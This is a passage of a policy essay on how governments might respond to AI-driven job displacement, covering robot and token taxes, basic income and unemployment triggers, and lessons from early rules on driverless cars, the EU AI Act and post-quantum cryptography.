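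### Wages, taxes and benefits

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, split this fear into three parts:

1. New technology reduces the demand for labour, so wages fall even though the economy produces more. Automation has already had this effect on many less-educated American workers.
2. Machines become able to do every kind of work, so production no longer needs people at all.
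3. Machines become cheaper than the cost of keeping a person alive, so nobody can live on a market wage.

The cost of a machine limits the wage for any job it can do. If a machine does a job for $15 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a person $20. In the past, workers moved to jobs that machines could not do. As economists often point out, the amount of work is not fixed, and people would keep some jobs even if machines were better at everything. But those jobs would not necessarily pay enough to live on.

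The second and third conditions were still absent in December 2026. AI could do a large amount of office work, but robots could do only a small part of physical work.

Falling wages would also affect public finances. Anthropic (2026) points out that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital, so the government loses revenue when income moves from workers to owners. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and pay 30% in tax, while owners receive 40 and pay 15%, giving revenue of 24. If machines then raise output to 120 but reduce workers' income to 36, revenue at the same tax rates falls to 23.4, while more people need benefits.

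In the same example, there would be enough money to compensate everyone. To restore the old revenue and replace the 16.8 that workers lost after tax, the government would have to raise the tax on owners to about 36%. Owners would still keep 54, compared with 34 before. This makes the large assumption that the higher tax doesn't reduce investment or drive companies abroad. A legislature would also have to more than double a tax on people who have just become much richer and probably more influential.

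### The 47% estimate

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk from computers, which was for years the best-known number in this debate. Frey, Osborne and other researchers judged by hand whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, and a statistical model extended those judgements to 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70% of being automatable, perhaps within "a decade or two".

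The estimate measured what computers might become able to do. It did not account for whether employers would find automation worth the money, or how many new jobs would appear. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, still described it as an estimate of jobs at risk. Many people read it as a forecast of unemployment. ITIF's *Oops* (2022), a critical review by an American think tank, took it to mean that technology would probably eliminate 47% of jobs.

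Employment has grown since 2013, when about 144 million Americans had jobs. The figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) imply about 166 million in November 2026, or 59.3% of the adult population, a slightly larger share than in 2013. But the two decades from 2013 are not over, and total employment is weak evidence of which tasks a computer can do.

The ranking of occupations is a better test, and parts of it look poor. Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians and application software developers a probability of automation of about 5% or less. By 2026 AI was proving famous theorems and, according to Amodei, writing most of the code at major AI companies. These occupations still exist, but a government that used the ranking to choose retraining courses might have trained displaced clerks as programmers.

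### What a robot tax would tax

Bill Gates made the robot tax famous in 2017 by suggesting that a robot that takes a person's job should be taxed at a similar level to the worker. Such a tax is simple to apply when a factory replaces ten welders with one machine, but much harder to apply to a new factory that never employed welders, because officials would have to guess how many people it would otherwise have hired.

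A government could instead tax the machines, but then it has to define a robot. A definition that requires a body covers a welding arm but not software that does the work of a hundred clerks. A broader one might include cash machines, dishwashers and spreadsheets. If the tax is a fixed amount per robot, makers can combine several machines into one to reduce the tax. Taxing a percentage of the purchase price avoids that problem, but companies can still claim that most of the price was for something other than the robot.

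In 2017, the European Parliament considered a draft resolution on robots which suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the reports to set taxes and social security contributions. It also asked countries to consider a basic income. The robot industry objected that a tax would harm competitiveness and employment, and members rejected both the tax and the basic income proposal. Rejecting the tax was reasonable, since nobody had a workable definition of what to tax. A reporting duty alone would have cost less and could have given governments better evidence about automation several years before they needed it.

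In August 2017, South Korea's government announced a cut to its tax break for automation, which newspapers called the world's first robot tax. Companies that invested in automation had been able to deduct 3% to 7% of the cost from their tax bill, depending on their size, and the government reduced this by up to two percentage points. A company that spent 1 billion won on machinery therefore lost at most 20 million won. Officials needed no new definition of a robot because they already had rules about which equipment qualified. South Korean factories kept installing robots and had more than 1,000 for every 10,000 workers by 2023. This is weak evidence about robot taxes, because a 2% increase in cost would be unlikely to stop many purchases.

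### A tax that should end

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) calculated when a robot tax would be worth having. In their model, which they explain on the economics website VoxEU, robots replace people in routine jobs and make people in other jobs more productive. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between the two groups but also reduces economic output.

The tax is worth having while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still working. Once they retire, the best tax rate is zero, because younger people can choose other occupations and a permanent tax would encourage some of them to train for work that machines do better. If the youngest of the workers who cannot switch was 40 in 2026 and retires at 67, the tax should end in 2053.

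Waiting for more evidence is less attractive for this tax than for most of the measures already discussed, because some of the workers it would protect retire every year. A sunset clause would also suit this tax well.

The result depends on young people being able to find other work. If AI also replaces people in non-routine jobs, the model no longer applies. Early evidence suggests that AI may hurt young workers first. Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?* cites a study by three Stanford economists that found that employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. A tax designed for workers near the end of their careers would do little for young people who can't find a first job.

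### Taxing AI instead of robots

Legislators in 2026 have mostly proposed taxes on AI companies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, although it would cost his own company money.

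The most detailed bill is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced in August. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA, a company would owe 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is higher. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%.

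Tokens are as awkward to tax as robots. Casar acknowledges in The American Prospect that companies could manipulate the token count. If the tax were a fixed amount per token, a developer could halve its bill by making each token twice as long. Taxing the tokens' value would prevent this, but someone would then have to estimate the value of tokens that a company uses itself instead of selling.

The tax would pay for public jobs in areas such as housing and child care. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, the computer scientist Serena Booth, who supports the bill, argues that it will raise little revenue if the fears about jobs are wrong. This is only partly true, because unemployment affects only the increases in the rate. A company with $50 billion in AI revenue would owe at least $1.5 billion a year at full employment, even if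 its products helped workers without replacing any.

### Payments that grow with displacement

Korinek and Juelfs would start a small basic income now. They would keep it small at first because they think benefits for people in need currently do more good for the same money, and $1,000 a month for every American would have used up almost all federal revenue in 2022. The payment would then rise automatically, without a new vote, as the amount of national income that does not come from labour grows. Suppose non-labour income is 40 out of a total of 100, and the government pays out 2.5% of it, which is 1. If the economy doubles in size and labour's share falls to 30%, non-labour income rises to 140 and the government pays out 3.5.

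This design requires no threshold and no proof that AI caused anything. However, profits usually fall faster than wages in a recession, so the payment could shrink when people need it most. Basing the payment on an average of several years would reduce this problem.

AI companies have proposed support that expands in steps. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* calls for cash, training and wage insurance to expand when disruption from AI passes "defined thresholds", but its summary does not define them. Anthropic's proposal is more specific and uses the unemployment rate as its main signal. Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill with its own threshold, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026).

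| Proposal | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Juelfs, 2022 | Growth in non-labour income | A small basic income rises |
| Schatz, February 2026 | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Regulators and grant and loan programmes put employment first |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Unspecified levels of disruption from AI | Cash, training and wage insurance expand |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Unemployment of about 10%, then a record level | Longer unemployment benefits and relief payments, then perhaps new taxes and a basic income |
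| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs, August 2026 | Unemployment above 5%, counting people who have given up looking | Higher taxes on AI and more public jobs |

Anthropic also wants some measures to start before AI displaces any workers, including investment accounts that would eventually cover every American. An account that started with $1,000 and grew 5% a year would hold about $2,650 after 20 years but only about $1,280 after five. The accounts would therefore help little if AI replaced many workers soon, as Anthropic admits.

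The proposals differ on whether people should have to work for the money. Casar's bill would create jobs. Korinek and Juelfs oppose work requirements because forcing people into jobs that machines do better wastes their time, but they would support jobs for those who want them during the transition. The better choice depends on how long the displacement lasts. Public jobs make sense if the labour market will recover in a few years. If it never does, the government would be paying for millions of jobs mainly to justify giving people an income. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a permanent one worse by tying income more closely to employment.

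### A worked trigger and a false alarm

Suppose Congress used Schatz's threshold to trigger payments of $1,000 a month to every unemployed person. Payments would begin after two quarters in a row with unemployment above 5.5% and end after the first quarter below that rate. The figures below are invented.

| Quarter | Unemployment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | No |
| 2 | 4.8% | No |
| 3 | 5.8% | No |
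| 4 | 6.6% | No |
| 5 | 6.9% | Yes |
| 6 | 6.4% | Yes |
| 7 | 5.9% | Yes |
| 8 | 5.3% | Yes |
| 9 | 4.9% | No |

With a labour force of about 172 million, the payments total about $126 billion. They start six months after unemployment crosses the threshold, by which time many families will have used up their savings.

The table does not show why people lost their jobs. High interest rates could produce the same numbers, and the government would then pay out $126 billion even though AI had not caused the job losses. All four American recessions since 1990 would have activated this trigger.

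Such a false alarm does little harm when it triggers income support, because people who lose their jobs in a recession need money too. Anthropic cites research on the 2008 recession and the pandemic, in which longer unemployment benefits helped families keep spending and did little to discourage them from looking for work. A false alarm would do more harm if it raised taxes on AI or slowed its use. Anthropic would support rules to control how fast companies replace workers if unemployment reached about 10%. Unemployment has reached that level without AI being the cause, at 10% in October 2009 and above 14% in April 2020.

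Congress could add a second condition, that economic output must be at a record high. Output falls in a recession but should rise if machines are replacing people. The condition would prevent a false alarm at the start of a recession but not during a slow recovery. In 2011, for example, American output was above its earlier peak while unemployment was still about 9%.

Triggers can also switch support off too early. The United States has had a trigger for extra unemployment benefits since 1970, in its Extended Benefits programme. Under the basic version, a state pays the extra benefits when the unemployment rate among its insured workers is at least 5% and at least 120% of its average over the same period in the previous two years. If automation raised that rate to 7% and kept it there, the second condition would eventually fail and the extra benefits would stop, even though unemployment had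 not fallen. States can adopt other triggers, but the basic one suits recessions much better than lasting displacement.

### The labour market in late 2026

By late 2026, American unemployment was well below all of these thresholds. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. If that million had all been looking for work instead, unemployment would have been about 4.6%. A trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate misses people who stop looking for work. Casar's bill partly corrects this by counting those who say they stopped because they see no suitable jobs.

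Wages rose by 3% over the year and prices by 3.7%, so the average worker could buy slightly less. Either labour-saving technology or ordinary inflation could have that effect. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to inflation and high interest rates. Investment in AI also helped manufacturers add 13,000 workers that month.

If companies were replacing workers rapidly, output per hour should also be rising quickly, because they would be producing the same goods with far fewer people. But a rise would not prove that AI was responsible, since output per hour also goes up when companies buy better machinery of any kind or lay off their least productive workers.

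Labour's share of income is just as hard to interpret. It should fall if machines are replacing people, but Korinek and Juelfs cite research showing that it had been falling in most countries for decades before companies used modern AI. A figure for the whole economy cannot separate the effect of AI from older causes such as trade, weaker unions and less competition between companies.

Comparing workers who are more and less exposed to AI is a better way to look for a cause. The Stanford finding about young workers comes from such a comparison, though companies may have hired fewer beginners for other reasons, and other studies have found little effect. Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory, quoted in Fortune (2026), saw no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" as of July. His finding carries some weight because it fits poorly with his own chief executive's warnings.

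Employers' explanations are less reliable. Rep. Foushee's office (2026) counts 54,694 job losses in 2025 for which employers cited AI, about 5% of the cuts they announced. A company may blame AI because that sounds better than admitting weak sales, or avoid mentioning AI because it fears bad publicity.

In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed making large companies report AI-related layoffs every quarter. Hawley cited projections of 10% to 20% unemployment within five years, and we can't tell from the 2026 figures whether those projections are right. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. Layoff reports would also miss much of the harm to young people, because they wouldn't show when companies stop hiring graduates.

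## How early rules have fared, and how they can be corrected

The mass displacement that these taxes and payments anticipate has not happened, so nobody can say how well they would work. Some older rules, for driverless cars, AI in Europe and quantum computers that could break codes, are easier to judge because a lot has happened since governments made them. These three cases cannot give a success rate, because they were chosen for their known outcomes and leave out rules for machines that never arrived. Nobody can know what would have happened without the rules, either. But the cases do show several ways in which early rules go wrong.

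### Driverless cars

Nevada's legislators passed their 2011 driverless car law by 36 votes to 6 in one chamber and 20 to 1 in the other. Calo (2011), in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*, knew of no law that prohibited driverless cars, so the state was probably permitting something already legal. But the law added conditions, and Justia's *2013 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2013) lists what the motor vehicle department's regulations had to cover, including minimum safety standards, insurance and limits on where companies could test.

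People expected self-driving cars soon. When California's governor signed a similar law in September 2012, The Day's *Google’s Brin joins California Gov. Jerry Brown at driverless car law signing* (2012) reported that the law would allow self-driving cars on the state's streets by 2015. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said they could be safe to use on public streets within five years, according to The World (2016). The first driverless taxi service for the public opened in Phoenix in 2020, three years later than Brin's estimate.

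Forecasts for self-driving cars that people could buy were less accurate. Fortune (2015) reported that Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, suggested they were about four years away, while most car executives said a decade or more. The executives were closer, since in July 2026 the driving systems widely on sale still needed an alert human driver. Self-driving cars had become available as taxis instead, and by November Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was running a taxi service in 15 American cities.

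Nevada's legislators seem to have expected private owners too. Their law provided for a special endorsement on the driver's licence of anyone who operated an autonomous vehicle, which does not suit a taxi with no driver. *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (Stinnesbeck, 2017) describes the legislature's 2017 revision, which allowed fully autonomous vehicles that could reach a safe state after a fault, made testers report certain crashes, and created permits for companies that run fleets. The revision came three years before the Phoenix service opened, so the original mistake did little damage. Legislating first did not bring Nevada the first service, since Waymo's first four cities were in Arizona, California and Texas.

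Crash reporting has been more useful. California has required reports from companies testing self-driving cars since 2014, and the federal government has since 2021. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute that American insurers fund, used the federal reports to compare Waymo with human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, per mile, than human drivers did.

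The reports were not designed for this purpose. In *Rise of the machines*, the institute's researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. One was a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. After removing incidents like that, they read the remaining descriptions and judged that an ordinary driver might have called the police in only 22% of cases. They don't think anyone can keep doing this by hand as the fleets grow.

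The rules also require companies to report their crashes but not their mileage, which is an obvious gap. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. The researchers counted 50 reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a rival, but without its mileage they could not tell whether its crash rate was high or low. Requiring companies to report mileage would have been a very small addition to the original rules.

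Waymo calculates that, over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes an upward adjustment because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. Without the adjustment, it would be about 2.6, and the reduction would still be about 74%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that injury comparisons can also mislead because driverless cars often travel empty and so have fewer people in them to hurt.

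These figures are good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, but weaker evidence that the rules made them safer, since Waymo had strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes anyway.

The freeway ban of November 2026 shows more clearly how a regulator can use a permit. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department also cited an incident in which a car tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction site incident involved no collisions or injuries.

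Crash reports alone would probably not have revealed this problem. California could act on a near miss, without waiting for an accident, because Waymo needed its permission to operate. The state could also require Waymo to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before the ban is lifted. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, although the order covered only California.

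Both analyses leave out freeways, so the injury figures are compatible with the ban, and the 82% figure doesn't show that the ban was unnecessary.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, classified AI systems by their intended use. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses and impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. European governments had begun discussing this gap by the end of 2021, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made it urgent. The European Parliament added duties for the developers of such models in June 2023, and negotiators kept a version of them in the final deal that December.

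The correction was fairly easy because the act was still a draft. If the EU had passed the 2021 text within a year, it would have had to reopen a law already in force. Slow legislation helped in this case, but it also delayed the duties for general-purpose models, which did not apply until August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT came out.

The high-risk duties have had the opposite problem. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the EU postponed them with six days to spare. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, describes the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, as the first formal set of amendments to the act. It entered into force on 27 July. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes two bans that legislators added at the same time. The main dates are now these:

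| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions that the EU did not postpone |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
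| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products |

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, also kept August 2026 as the start of its full enforcement role, according to ComplexDiscovery.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the postponement was partly meant to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties apply. Lewis Silkin also mentions the aim of reducing the regulatory burden. The first reason is fair, because a company can hardly prove that its hiring software is accurate enough if nobody has set out how to measure accuracy. But the EU chose the original date before it knew how long the standards would take. The delay also favours companies that did not prepare over those that did, and job applicants have to wait another 16 months for the protection. Software that screens applicants was in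 use before 2021, so this part of the act was not written ahead of the capability it regulates.

The EU has been inconsistent about missing standards. Le Fil Robotique notes that the AI Act's delay does not change the start date of the Machinery Regulation, although the standard for walking robots is also unfinished. The most likely justification is that the regulation replaces an older machinery law, so manufacturers already know most of the procedure.

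### Post-quantum cryptography

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as factoring a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve some of these problems quickly. As of December 2026, no such machine was known to exist. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nevertheless asked for replacement methods in 2016, and in August 2024 it published its first three standards for "post-quantum" cryptography.

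Starting so early was reasonable because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a National Security Agency warning that adversaries are already doing this. Suppose a hospital has to keep each record secret for 20 years and needs six years to change its systems. It has to start at least 26 years before anyone can break the old encryption, because a record encrypted the old way at the end of the sixth year must stay secret for another 20.

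The early start also gave researchers time to attack the candidates. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, which had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection, in about an hour on an ordinary processor. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model helped the company's researchers significantly weaken HAWK, another post-quantum scheme, in July. The HAWK result did not affect any production system.

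Then AI found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately discovered them while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

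The standards were designed for quantum computers, but they also protected against an attack by AI. They replaced the vulnerable mathematics, so the protection works regardless of who or what finds the flaw. A rule restricting the sale of quantum computers would not have helped against the AI attack.

Luck also played a part. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that separate work by Anthropic left the company "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind two of the new standards over the long run, although it found no practical way to break them. If the result had been more serious, organisations that switched early might have had to switch again. The NSA therefore stresses that systems should be easy to change as well as strong, which is close to what Collingridge recommended for technology in general.

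The standards' main weakness has been slow adoption. More than two years after NIST published them, even Anthropic and OpenAI were several years from finishing their switch, though they now plan to complete it in the first half of 2027. A 2026 executive order moved the federal government's deadline from 2035 to 2030. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2 December 2026), eight technology companies backed official advice to switch as soon as possible.

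Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old ones. He is right about the new schemes, since a flaw is easiest to fix before everyone depends on them. But for secrets that somebody has already copied in the old encryption, it would have been better if AI had gained this ability a few years later.

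### Four kinds of error

People often say that a rule came "too soon" when they mean that something else was wrong with it. Asking what would have happened if the same rule had started on a different date helps to separate errors of timing from other errors.

| Error | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | The same rule would have worked better, or cost less, if it had started later | The first start date for the EU's high-risk duties |
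| Too late | The same rule would have prevented more harm if it had started sooner | The EU's duties for general-purpose models |
| Aimed at the wrong thing | No start date would have made the rule work | Nevada's licence endorsement, applied to driverless taxis |
| Right but unenforced | The rule suits the problem, but few people have to follow it yet or nobody checks | Post-quantum standards before the deadlines |

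The European Parliament's electronic person also belongs in the third row, because victims needed somebody with money more than they needed another defendant.

Postponing a rule helps if it came too early, but does harm if the real problem was weak enforcement. The EU's duties for high-risk AI could have either problem. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and companies use them, the original date was too early. If the standards are late again and the EU grants another delay, the duties will look more like a law that nobody is willing to enforce.

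The harm from an error also depends on what the rule does. Nevada's law came nine years before the first public service, but being early did little harm because the law mostly gave permission. A ban that early could have stopped the testing that made the service possible.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause suits a rule that may prove unnecessary, because supporters must argue for it again at each renewal, when people know more. But a rule about a capability that does not exist yet can expire before there is anything to learn. A five-year sunset on Nevada's law would have ended it in 2016, four years before the Phoenix service opened. The Pentagon's AI steering committee, which expires at the end of 2027, could have the same problem.

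Frequent renewals also raise the risk that a rule will lapse before the capability it covers exists. Suppose a rule has a 90% chance of being renewed at each vote, and the capability arrives in the ninth year. If votes are held every two years, the rule must pass four of them and has only about a 66% chance of still being in force. If votes are held every five years, it must pass one, and the chance is 90%.

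A rule can also lapse without anyone deciding that it is unnecessary. In July 2023 the US Congress failed to renew a programme that set standards for protecting chemical plants from terrorist attack, and federal inspectors lost their power to enforce them. Legislatures can also make the opposite mistake and renew a law out of habit. South Korea extended its 2008 robot law by ten years, though the ethics charter that the law provides for is still not known to exist.

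Legislators could avoid part of this problem by counting the deadline from when the capability arrives, for example by setting it five years after the first public sale. They would then need a clear test of whether the capability has arrived, which is easy to define for a robot on sale but very hard to define for AGI.

### Scheduled reviews

A review leaves the rule in force while officials study it, so the rule cannot lapse by accident. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires the Commission to check the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year and to evaluate the whole act by August 2029, then every four years. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow more than a hundredfold in the four years between full evaluations.

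More frequent reviews, such as the six-monthly assessments in the British superintelligence bill, reduce that problem, but a review only produces a report, and someone still has to change the law. The Commission proposed postponing the AI Act in November 2025, and the postponement took eight months to become law even with a deadline approaching. Until the last week, companies could not be sure which date would apply. A review is therefore more useful if it begins well before the date it might change, and if officials must either act on its findings or publish their reasons for not acting.

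### Powers to amend by regulation

Legislators can avoid some of this delay by letting officials change the details. Nevada's motor vehicle department could write and revise safety standards without a new vote. The European Commission can add to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the member governments object within a few months.

Such powers usually work only within the categories the drafters thought of. Under the 2021 proposal, the Commission could have added a new use only in an area already on the list, such as employment or education. That power was the proposal's main built-in way to keep up with change, but the Commission could not have used it to set duties for general-purpose models, the biggest change of the following two years. Nevada's legislature likewise had to act before the state could have permits for driverless fleets.

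A broader power would have covered both cases, but officials can use it to weaken a rule as quickly as to strengthen it, and with less public debate than a bill receives. Requiring officials to publish their evidence and letting legislators reverse the change would limit this danger. These safeguards would also slow officials down, though probably much less than having to pass a new law.

### Trial periods

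In a trial, regulators allow a technology on a small scale and widen the permission when it performs well. Driverless cars reached the public this way, first with an employee at the wheel, then without one in limited areas. Of the four tools, only a trial produces new evidence about the technology itself.

Trials are poor at detecting rare harms. In the United States about one person dies for every 80 million miles of driving. A driverless fleet with the same death rate would average three deaths in 240 million miles and have about a 5% chance of none. A company would therefore need roughly 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were safer than average. Waymo needed years of commercial service to drive that far, so no trial that ends before the public launch could show this.

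A trial can also miss the conditions that matter most. Waymo's cars had driven on California's freeways for years before the company began offering public rides there in November 2025. A year later, the state banned them because they kept entering construction zones. Regulators who use trials need to keep the power to withdraw permission afterward, as California did.
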